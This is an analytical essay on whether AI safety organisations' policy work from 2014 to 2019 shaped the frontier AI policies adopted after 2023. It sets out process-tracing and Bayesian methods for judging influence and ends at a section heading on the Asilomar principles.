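# Did early AI safety policy work change later AI policy? The evidence on efforts before 2020

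## What did AI safety groups do in policy before 2020, and which policies came after 2023?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm as it grows more capable. People have raised it with governments since the mid-2010s. Between 2014 and 2019, a few research institutes and charities, most of them in Oxford, Cambridge and the Boston area, organised open letters, drafted principles, gave evidence to parliaments and talked to official expert groups. In 2023, governments began to adopt policies for the most capable AI systems, some of which explicitly addressed catastrophic harm. Participants and critics disagree about how much the earlier work influenced these policies.

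### The organisations

The oldest of the university centres was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, called his history of the place an epitaph and warned that it was neither unbiased nor complete. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that outthink people and how anyone might control them, brought the subject to a general audience. Sales passed 250,000 copies, by the count in the University of Oxford's *AI*, a REF impact case study. (Such a study is a five-page account of a university's influence outside academia, which the university submits to the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of research.)

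The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012, according to the University of Cambridge's own case study, *Existential Risk*. Price later directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also in Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates CFI's founding to October 2016. Belfield worked at CSER, so his chronology of these years is a participant's account.

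The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tallinn also co-founded, began in the Boston area in 2014 and ran the conferences that produced the best-known letter and principles. In 2018 FHI opened the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, to study the politics of advanced AI and advise decision-makers.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped found. According to the University of Oxford, it had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $1,995,425 for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), mainly to build reserves and hire staff.

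These organisations overlapped. Tallinn and Price were each involved in two of them, and in 2016 FHI, CSER and FLI made a joint submission to Parliament with a smaller group, the Global Priorities Project. A list of five such groups therefore represents fewer than five independent opinions.

### Safety as distinct from ethics

The groups' central idea was existential risk. Bostrom defined this as anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy its chance of a desirable future, a definition that appears in an earlier Oxford case study, the REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*. In AI, the groups worried about systems that did not yet exist. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, evidence he sent to the House of Commons in April 2016, Price acknowledged that AI was then good only at narrow tasks. He was writing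 about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can. He thought it might be decades away and would have a very large effect, but he could not tell whether that effect would be good or bad.

People in AI ethics worked on the harms that biased, opaque and unaccountable decisions were already causing. They had their own organisations, and Belfield lists the workshop series Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (December 2014), the Algorithmic Justice League (November 2016) and the AI Now Institute (November 2017). Their vocabulary was also close to that of members of Parliament. The Oxford Martin School (2016), FHI's home within the university, summarised the main concerns of the Commons Science and Technology Committee's October 2016 report on robotics and AI as transparency, lack of bias and accountability.

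Price thought that long-term and immediate questions competed for officials' attention. He wanted a public body with an explicitly long-term remit because he feared that officials would otherwise always put the immediate ones first.

In practice, the line between AI ethics and AI safety was blurred. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover privacy and shared prosperity as well as superintelligence. Of the 23 principles, thirteen come under "Ethics and Values" and only five under "Longer-term Issues". Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for CSER but began with who gains from AI before turning to catastrophe. Belfield also treats ethics and safety under one heading.

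Because the two traditions overlap, a later rule about transparency could have come from either one, or from neither. A later rule about catastrophic risk from general-purpose systems is stronger evidence of the safety groups' influence, though other people could have reached the same concern independently.

### The early efforts, 2014 to 2019

Policy work in the ordinary sense began in January 2015, at a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico. The conference produced FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter whose signatories included Bostrom, Price, and the heads of DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. Six months later, FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) dealt with a much nearer danger, weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential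 Risk's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the letter was addressed to the United Nations.

On 24 May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2016). (Oxford's case study wrongly dates the session to March.) He said that in surveys the average expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. Asked what legislators should do, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and advised against trying to write any. He recommended instead making sure that rules for present systems would still work if those systems became far more powerful.

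| Date | Effort | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter (Future of Life Institute) | AI researchers | More research on making AI systems robust and beneficial |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter (Future of Life Institute) | United Nations | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control |
| April 2016 | Written evidence from Price | Commons Science and Technology Committee | A standing body, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI |
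| May 2016 | Cotton-Barratt's oral evidence (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee) | The same committee | Rules robust to radical improvements in AI |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles (Future of Life Institute) | AI researchers, developers and policy-makers | Among 23 principles, planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact |
| October 2017 | Evidence from FHI, CSER and CFI; the request is CSER's (Beard) | Lords Select Committee on AI | Attention to the distribution of benefits, to catastrophic risk and to the ways in which intervention can help or backfire |
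| 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by FHI, CSER and others (University of Cambridge) | AI researchers and policy-makers | More care over publishing results, with risk assessments beforehand in some cases |
| From 2018 | CSER's two written submissions and its discussions with the expert group (University of Cambridge) | European Commission and its High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 experts appointed in 2018 | Advice on European AI policy, which the Commission set out in a White Paper in 2020 |

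The dates here are when the events happened. FLI's website shows later publication dates for both letters and for the principles, so a timeline built from the website can be wrong.

The table leaves out contacts with no recorded request. For example, Bostrom and CSER's Shahar Avin spoke at a meeting in Parliament in July 2017 on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. (An APPG, or all-party parliamentary group, is an informal group of parliamentarians with a shared interest and no official powers.) CSER staff also contributed to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018.

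The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group in California, answered a 2016 request for information from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The request drew 161 responses (White House, 2016). The office's final report recommended investment in research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage them. MIRI called this recommendation very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

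### The later policies

The six entries in the second list all deal with large models that can do many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The EU calls these general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls them foundation models and uses "frontier" only for the most capable ones.

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration there acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time to test advanced models. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still operates under that name. Neither the summit nor the institute has a statutory basis.

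President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, so if early AI safety work influenced the order, it influenced a policy that lasted less than fifteen months.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

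In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, and asked three academic leaders for a report on how to govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues delivered it in June 2025. They favoured transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and adverse event reporting, and took no position on any particular bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

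When that report appeared, legislators in New York and Illinois were still considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026; Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). The state's legislative record still needs to be checked for whether and when the Illinois bill, SB 315, binds developers, before anyone is given credit for it.

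### The gap of 2020 to 2022

The groups remained active during the roughly three years between the end of the first list and the start of the second. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) was evidence submitted to the Cabinet Office on CSER's behalf in September 2021 for a new national resilience strategy. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.1 million in 2021 for FHI's early-career researchers. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the Cabinet Office evidence, later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. There she co-wrote a submission to a new inquiry by the same Commons committee that had heard Cotton-Barratt (CLTR, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*). A British official who had absorbed the groups' thinking by 2023 could therefore have got it from any of this later work rather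 than from a hearing in 2016.

The universities' claims of credit don't cover any policy on the second list either, because both documents are older than those policies. Oxford claimed effects up to 31 December 2020, and Cambridge wrote its account for the same national assessment. At best, the documents show that the early work had reached an intermediate stage, such as a committee's recommendation, and somebody else would have had to take it further.

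Meanwhile, the technology had changed. None of the requests in the table covers language models or a threshold of computing power above which developers have special duties. Both entered policy later, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave ministers their own reasons to act.

None of this rules out a link between the early work and later policy. Belfield argued in 2020 that expert communities have most influence early, before the terms of a debate are settled, and that the activism of 2015 had helped to set those terms for AI. Cotton-Barratt had made a similar point to the Commons committee when he spoke of "a bit of stickiness in the way things are set up". If they were right, the effect might have survived mainly in officials who took catastrophic risk seriously in 2023 but no longer remembered where they had first met the idea. That kind of influence would leave very few documents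 from 2020 to 2022, so a lack of documents from those years can't tell us whether it existed.

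## How can one tell whether early work changed a later policy?

The counterfactual influence of an effort, such as writing a letter or giving evidence, is the difference between what happened to policy and what would have happened if nobody had made the effort. If governments would have adopted the same policy on the same date anyway, the effort had no counterfactual influence on it, even if many people read the letter. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the effort, so any estimate of influence is partly a guess about what other people would have done.

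### Two histories

The answer depends on how much of the early work one imagines removing. If Owen Cotton-Barratt had not spoken to the Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016, the committee would still have had Huw Price's written evidence, and Parliament would still have had the joint submission from FHI, CSER and FLI. Removing that one hearing would probably have changed very little. Removing all the safety organisations from 2014 onwards could have had a big effect, even if no single effort did. Anyone who claims that early work influenced policy therefore has to specify how much of it they are imagining removed.

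Anyone who claims that early work changed a later policy also has to say whether it changed the policy's existence, wording or timing. Sometimes the effect is that a policy was never written, which leaves almost no evidence for a historian to find. For example, Cotton-Barratt advised legislators against writing definitive answers to the long-term questions, and if they listened, the result was that they didn't write such a law.

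Timing matters because many policies would have come sooner or later. An effort that brings a rule forward from 2026 to 2024 has produced two years of the rule, which is less than producing the rule but more than nothing. Both kinds of influence fit on one scale, expected years in force. Write $P_1(t)$ for the probability that the policy is in force at time $t$ given the effort, and $P_0(t)$ for the probability without it:

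$$\text{influence} = \int \left[P_1(t) - P_0(t)\right] dt$$

Over a ten-year period, an effort that raises the chance of a policy being in force from 50% to 60% throughout adds one expected year of that policy. An effort also adds one year if it brings forward by twelve months a policy that was certain to be adopted anyway. The formula counts all years equally, although a rule may matter much more in some years than in others. It also limits how much influence anyone can claim over a short-lived policy. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, so nobody can have contributed more than about 1.2 years of it, apart from any habits that companies and agencies kept afterwards. The formula measures only influence, not the quality of the policy, and a rule that arrives early may also be a worse rule.

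### Process tracing and its four tests

We can't compare Britain with a version of itself that never held the 2016 hearing. Political scientists have the same problem with most single events, and one method they use is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking whether each step it implies left the evidence it should have left. If a submission to Parliament in 2016 shaped a policy in 2023, somebody on the committee must have taken in the submission, the idea must have passed from the committee to officials, and some of those officials, or people they had briefed, must still have held it when they drafted the policy. Each step should have left some evidence, perhaps a footnote, an email or a memory.

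Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts it into four tests, based on whether failing the test rules out a hypothesis and whether passing confirms it.

Passing a **straw-in-the-wind** test is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that early work changed a policy. For example, the claim becomes slightly more plausible if an official who drafted the policy once attended a workshop at FHI, and slightly less plausible if no such official turns up.

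Failing a **hoop** test rules out a claim of influence, but passing one does not confirm it. For example, a submission must be older than the clause it supposedly shaped. Being older does not show that it shaped the clause, because the submissions from everyone else who wrote to the committee that year would also pass the test.

Passing a **smoking-gun** test is sufficient but not necessary to confirm a claim. For example, an internal note in which the drafter credits the submission would confirm the claim. Not finding one would weaken the claim only slightly, because drafters seldom write such notes and departments seldom release them.

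A **doubly decisive** test confirms one account and eliminates the others. A complete drafting file that recorded where every clause came from would do this, but hardly any policy has one, so investigators usually try to get the same effect by combining weaker tests.

The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* calls the two middle kinds evidence one "needs to find" and evidence one would "love to find". It helps to write both lists before looking, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a missing document was never important.

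Process tracing can establish how a cause produced an effect, but according to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, it cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. Even a complete set of documents tracing a law back to a hearing would not show whether testimony from a different witness would have led to the same law.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

The reasoning behind the four tests is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds. If $H$ is the hypothesis that the submission shaped the clause and $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

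$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The right-hand side contains the odds beforehand and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence changes the odds only through this ratio, so evidence that was very likely under the hypothesis does not change them if it was equally likely otherwise.

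Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior odds that a submission shaped a clause are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. An investigator then finds an unusual phrase in both texts. She puts the probability of finding it at 0.6 if the submission shaped the clause and 0.1 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the probability rises to 60%.

Now suppose she has, instead of the phrase, a letter from a friendly official praising the submission's influence. If the submission did shape the clause, the chance of getting such a letter was 0.9. If it did not, the chance was still 0.6, because officials are polite and people ask for letters from those likely to write kind ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the probability rises to about 27%.

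She would have learned more if the letter had not arrived. If even a friendly official will not vouch for the claim, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.4 and the probability falls from 20% to about 6%. A friendly testimonial therefore works rather like a hoop test, since getting one adds almost no support for the claim but failing to get one counts against it.

If the phrase and the letter are independent pieces of evidence, she can multiply the two ratios and reach 69%. If the official wrote the letter after the submission's author showed him the matching phrase, the letter adds almost nothing and her estimate stays near 60%. The World Bank gives the example of two colleagues who tell the same story, which might be two eyewitness accounts or one account they agreed on beforehand. The same caution applies to the overlapping safety organisations.

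Invented numbers also show how the four tests differ in degree. In each row of the table the claim starts at 20%.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the submission shaped the clause | Chance if it did not | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking-gun | 0.3 | 0.01 | 88% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 96% | 1% |

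The boundaries between the rows are a matter of judgement, and Collier acknowledges this by calling the rows a heuristic rather than a rigid scheme. In a 2019 addendum, he also points to later work that treats the two underlying questions as continuous scales.

The method's weakness is that its result depends on estimates nobody can look up. In the shared-phrase example, finding the phrase raises a starting probability of 5% to only 24%, but raises even odds to 86%. The result depends even more on the 0.1 chance of finding the phrase without any influence. If the phrase was already common at conferences and in newspapers, that chance might be 0.4, and the phrase would then be no stronger evidence than the friendly letter. The World Bank recommends leaving these numbers out of final evaluation reports unless someone can quantify them meaningfully, and offers a verbal scale adapted from a 1968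 CIA document. On that scale, the investigator who finds the phrase moves from "very probably not" to "somewhat more likely than not". I would not want more precision than that for most claims about AI policy, but working through the arithmetic once helps guard against giving testimonials too much weight.

### When several causes would each have been enough

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it, so removing any one of them would not have changed it. Suppose two witnesses recommend the same thing to a committee, and either alone would have persuaded it. If one had stayed away, the committee would still have made the recommendation because it heard the other. Each witness therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero, but the pair has the whole effect, since the committee would have made no recommendation if neither had come.

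Two witnesses can both truthfully claim to have persuaded the committee if either one's testimony would have been enough. Process tracing might even find a smoking gun for each of them, but it would not show how to divide the credit. The usual method for that is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what each witness adds over every possible order of arrival. Whoever comes first adds the whole recommendation, and whoever comes second adds nothing. Each witness comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

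If the committee instead acts only after hearing both witnesses, removing either one removes the recommendation, so each has the full counterfactual effect. These effects add up to twice what happened. Each witness's Shapley value is still one half. Shapley values always add up to exactly what the group achieved, but here they are the same whether the committee needed both witnesses or only one. They measure attribution, meaning who deserves what share, rather than counterfactual influence.

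The shares also depend on who counts as a separate participant. If one of the two witnesses represents a pair of closely linked institutes, and each institute instead sends its own witness, there are three witnesses with a third of the credit each. The linked institutes then hold two thirds of the credit for the same argument. This is a risk with organisations that shared founders, and in cases such as the parliamentary recommendation that centres at both Oxford and Cambridge claim credit for. If the committee's own staff would have proposed the idea without any witness, every witness's share is zero.

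Overdetermination is also the main difficulty in explaining the policies of 2023. The release of ChatGPT and a decade of work by safety groups may each have been enough to get ministers to consider AI risk, or both may have been necessary. Collier warns in an addendum that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive, so evidence that ChatGPT mattered is not necessarily evidence against the influence of the earlier work.

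### Contribution analysis

Evaluators often settle for the weaker claim that a programme was one of the causes of a result, even if the result might have happened without it. Both witnesses in the example above contributed in this sense, although the committee needed only one of them. To test such a claim, evaluators can use contribution analysis, in which they write down how the programme was supposed to work, gather evidence for each link, and consider what else could explain the result.

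Evaluators have decent reasons to settle for showing contribution. Those who pay for evaluations often ask about it, as BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* notes, and evidence of contribution is easier to get than evidence of what would have happened otherwise. But contribution analysis can give evaluators little guidance on what data to collect and how to judge it, so they may find what they hoped to find. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, therefore add process-tracing tests to it. They tried the combination on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school and preferred it to either method alone. They describe the change as a move from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence". BetterEvaluation describes a similar method, contribution tracing, using a campaign for universal health care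 in Ghana, which is closer to lobbying than the teaching programme is.

A well-supported claim that early work contributed to a later policy is useful, but it becomes misleading when someone summarises it a few years later and writes "led to" instead of "contributed to".

### The kinds of evidence and their faults

Citations are the easiest evidence to find. A footnote in a government report proves that somebody knew the work existed, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Officials also cite experts to support what they had already decided, and parliamentary committees routinely cite their witnesses. Citations can also miss influence, because statutes have no footnotes to think tanks and a group could shape a law without appearing in it. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes for CSER's own researchers, includes citations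 in government reports among its indicators of policy impact. It also includes gaining new skills, which is a useful result of meeting officials but not a change in policy.

**Comparing drafts with final texts** gives much better evidence, because it can show when an idea entered. The World Bank's evaluators did this to find out whether a World Bank report had influenced one country's reforms. At first a domestic think tank looked like the more important source, and the final documents alone would not have corrected that impression. The evaluators compared what the think tank had written before its staff began monthly meetings with World Bank officials, successive drafts of the World Bank report, and the think tank's later report to the government. Many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's early papers but appeared in the early World Bank drafts and then in the think tank's later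 report, which showed that they had come from the World Bank.

Even this careful comparison had weaknesses. The evaluators were unable to interview the national officials, received only brief and vague answers from the think tank, and belonged to the institution whose influence they were judging. They counted shared wording as strong evidence only if it appeared in the World Bank's text first and nobody else had proposed anything similar. That second condition is hard to meet in AI policy, where the same few ideas appeared in dozens of reports. The drafts needed for a comparison can also be unavailable. The EU publishes its legislative proposals and amendments, but governments rarely publish drafts of declarations they negotiated in private, such as the Bletchley Declaration.

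**Testimonials** can describe meetings that left no written record. But the claimant chooses whom to ask, the person asked has little reason to be critical, and both may misremember events from years earlier. Testimony is stronger evidence when the witness has a reason not to give it, for example when a minister admits that an idea came from outside the department, or when a critic of a group concedes its influence. The World Bank's evaluators took it as strong evidence when a country's head of state cited their institution in an official speech, since they had not expected him to do so.

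**Lobbying registers** can show that a meeting took place, and sometimes its subject, which makes them useful for hoop tests. They rarely record what anyone said. Their coverage is also patchy. The British statutory register, for example, applies to consultants who lobby for clients, so it does not list a university researcher who talks to a civil servant. The lack of an entry is therefore weak evidence that no contact took place.

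**Career records** show where people worked and when. If a researcher moved from a safety group to a government unit before the unit wrote a policy, they could have brought the group's ideas into it. But the records do not show what the researcher did in the job, or whether the unit would otherwise have hired someone with similar views.

### REF impact case studies

Universities' own claims about these efforts come mostly from REF impact case studies. The four UK higher-education funding bodies run the REF, and expert panels grade the submissions. Universities submitted more than 6,000 case studies in 2021, according to *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023).

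The university writes the case study and has money at stake, because the funding bodies planned to use the results to inform research funding from the academic year 2022–23 (REF, 2020). Impact made up 25% of the overall result, publications 60% and the research environment 15%, according to *REF 2021 Panel criteria and working methods*, a set of slides by David Price, who chaired one of the main panels. The number of case studies depended on staff numbers. Under the consultation draft of the REF guidance, a department submitting 40 staff would have to submit four case studies, each worth about 6% of its overall result, and a missing one would get the lowest grade, "unclassified".

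The draft told departments to select their strongest case studies, which did not have to represent their research as a whole. A reader who sees only these case studies therefore sees only the successes.

The REF draft set a demanding counterfactual test, under which research "underpinned" an impact if the impact would not have happened, or would have been significantly smaller, without it. The final rules loosened this test for the social sciences, arts and humanities, whose panels state in the REF's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) that "underpinning" does not imply a directly causal relationship. The draft also allowed several departments, in the same university or different ones, to claim the same impact if each had made a "distinct and material contribution". Two departments can both meet that condition even if neither was indispensable.

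The checking was fairly light. Universities had to name outside sources who could corroborate their claims and submit their evidence, but under the draft guidance the panels would not routinely see it. The final criteria let panels use this evidence only to verify claims during an audit. Universities were also asked to make clear whether a person giving a testimonial had taken part in the events or was reporting on them. The case studies are advocacy documents, though that does not make them dishonest. Their references are the valuable part, because anyone can look up a cited report and check whether it contains the recommendation.

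In the summary of its own case study, which Rios Rojas and colleagues reprint, CSER credits its "research and lobbying activity" with leading governments and AI businesses around the world to introduce measures against existential risk. The specific achievements it names are smaller, and none is a law or a budget: a new all-party parliamentary group, a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and changed norms about publishing AI research and assessing its risks.

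The 2021 case studies could not include policies from 2023 or later as impacts because the rules required impacts to occur between 1 August 2013 and 31 December 2020. According to REF, the period originally ended in July 2020, but the funding bodies extended it because of the pandemic. REF (2021) explained that universities could collect evidence later, but only for impacts within the period, and the draft guidance barred panels from crediting anticipated future effects. The absence of the Bletchley summit or the EU AI Act from a case study is therefore not evidence against influence on them.

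The absence of earlier policy changes from a case study is more informative. A department that had changed a law or a budget before 2021 had every reason to report it, so if its case study lists only meetings and citations, there was probably nothing bigger to include. The period may have been too short for larger effects to appear. Stevenson and colleagues found an average of about ten years from the start of the research to the end of its impact, and most of the AI work in question began around 2014 or later. That average includes only impacts that had already occurred, so it may understate how long slower ones take.

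### Two ratings

Each effort needs two separate ratings, one for how far it can be traced through documents and one for whether it made a difference.

| Level | What is on record |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only contact or a submission |
| 1 | A citation of the effort |
| 2 | An advisory body's adoption of its recommendation |
| 3 | A change in a funded or binding policy |

An effort gets the highest level that the documents support, whatever the people behind it claim. If a committee only publishes a submission on its website, the submission is on record, which is level 0. If the committee makes the submission's proposal one of its own recommendations, the effort reaches level 2, even if the government then rejects it. Level 3 requires documents that connect the effort to the budget or the binding rule, not just a resemblance between them.

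The second rating is the strength of the counterfactual case:

- **Weak:** other people were offering the same proposal, or events would probably have produced the policy anyway, or there is no good evidence about the alternative.
- **Moderate:** there is specific evidence that the policy would have come later or in a different form without the effort, but at least one rival explanation survives.
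- **Strong:** there is good evidence that officials did not intend to act, that nobody else was likely to persuade them, and that this effort did.

A weak rating means that the evidence for influence is weak, not that the effort had no influence. Efforts that worked through private conversations may have had considerable influence despite a weak rating.

An effort can rate well on either measure without rating well on the other. A witness who repeats what ten others have told a committee might reach level 3 with a weak counterfactual case. A researcher who persuades an otherwise indifferent advisory body to adopt an idea nobody else had proposed might have a strong counterfactual case but reach only level 2, if the government ignores the advice. A third fact to record is whether the trace extends past 2023, since an effort could have changed a government budget in 2018 and had no connection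 with the policies that followed ChatGPT.

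## Did the open letters and the Asilomar principles lead to any rule?

The best-known early efforts were two open letters in 2015 and the Asilomar principles in 2017, all published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Thousands of people signed each of them, but signing did not commit anyone to anything, and no government had to respond.

### The research letter of January 2015

In the letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference, the signatories recommended only more research on how to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and they did not ask any government to act. They wanted this research to draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science, and they attached a list of examples from the Future of Life Institute.

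The letter was also very mild. The Future of Life Institute's text refers to "potential pitfalls" and does not contain the words extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. This helps to explain the range of people who signed. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three co-founders of DeepMind and the president of the field's main scientific society. The count later passed 11,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, all signed. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning the public about extinction and LeCun was dismissing the idea, so their signatures in 2015 can't have meant that they agreed about it.

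The letter's clearest result was a donation for research. On 15 January Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced $10 million for grants to carry out its recommendation, with FLI as administrator, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. That was about five times what Open Philanthropy recommended for the Future of Humanity Institute two years later. The gift's stated purpose ties it to the letter, but Musk might have given the same money after the conference even without a letter. He was already an adviser to CSER, and the conference, the letter and the donation all came from one circle of people in a short time. The case that the letter itself increased research funding is therefore moderate.

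The grants were a private gift to researchers, not a policy, so the letter could have changed a rule only if the grants paid for research or careers that a government later drew on. As an attempt to influence policy, the letter is at level 0, and the case that policy would have been different without it is weak.

The vocabulary of later official texts is weak evidence against Belfield's view that the activism of 2015 carried through into the ethical principles governments wrote. The letter's key word was "beneficial", but officials settled on "trustworthy". The EU's expert group put that word in the title of its ethics guidelines. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, wrote in Communications of the ACM's *AI Policies Redux* of a consensus at the United Nations on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The evidence is weak because officials can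 take over an idea and rename it.

### The autonomous weapons letter of July 2015

The second letter was about autonomous weapons, such as armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human chooses.

Their argument was mainly about cost. Nuclear weapons require costly or rare materials, but autonomous weapons would be cheap for every significant military power to mass-produce. If one major power developed them, the others would follow, and the weapons would soon reach terrorists and warlords. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

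The idea for the letter came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). FLI organised it and checked the signatures. This affects how much credit FLI deserves for the letter, because Russell could have published a similar one through a professional association, though perhaps with fewer famous names.

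About 1,500 people had signed the letter when it came out on 28 July. An early count by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced, had 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The other 85% came from the public and other endorsers. The total on FLI's website later reached 34,378.

The timing rules out the claim that the letter put autonomous weapons on the international agenda. Campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. In late 2013 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing the subject. They had already met about it in April 2015, three months before the letter. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped to publicise the letter, made a more modest claim at the time, telling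 Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

The timing fits that more modest claim, because the countries replaced their informal meetings of experts with a formal Group of Governmental Experts after the letter. But the talks were already progressing, so the order of events alone doesn't show that the letter sped them up. No diplomat is known to have cited the letter as a reason for the change.

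The letter's main contribution was probably expert authority. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* described it as significant because so many signatories were among those who knew most about AI and robotics. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 14 current and past presidents of professional associations among the signatories. Diplomats could learn from the letter that the people able to build these weapons thought they were feasible within years and did not want to build them. The campaign welcomed the signatories as recruits to an already growing movement.

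Researchers had a more visible effect when they threatened to withhold their work. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The pressure on the university came from the boycott, though the letter may have made it easier to organise.

**Where the talks stand.** Belfield acknowledged in 2020 that the AI community had not secured a ban or stopped military research on AI. The talks have continued since then, and in 2023 the countries asked the expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Any account of how much the group has agreed should first be checked against the UN's record of this year's sessions. Even a treaty would be weak evidence of the letter's influence, because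 eleven years of diplomacy, campaigning and weapons development would separate the two.

The letter rates level 0 on the evidence of the talks themselves. It was famous, so a search of delegations' speeches would probably find a citation, which would raise it to level 1. The case that the letter made a difference is weak, since the campaign and the UN process both existed without it. None of the policies for general-purpose AI models from 2023 onward regulates weapons, so success at the UN would have been separate from any influence on those policies.

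### The Asilomar principles of January 2017

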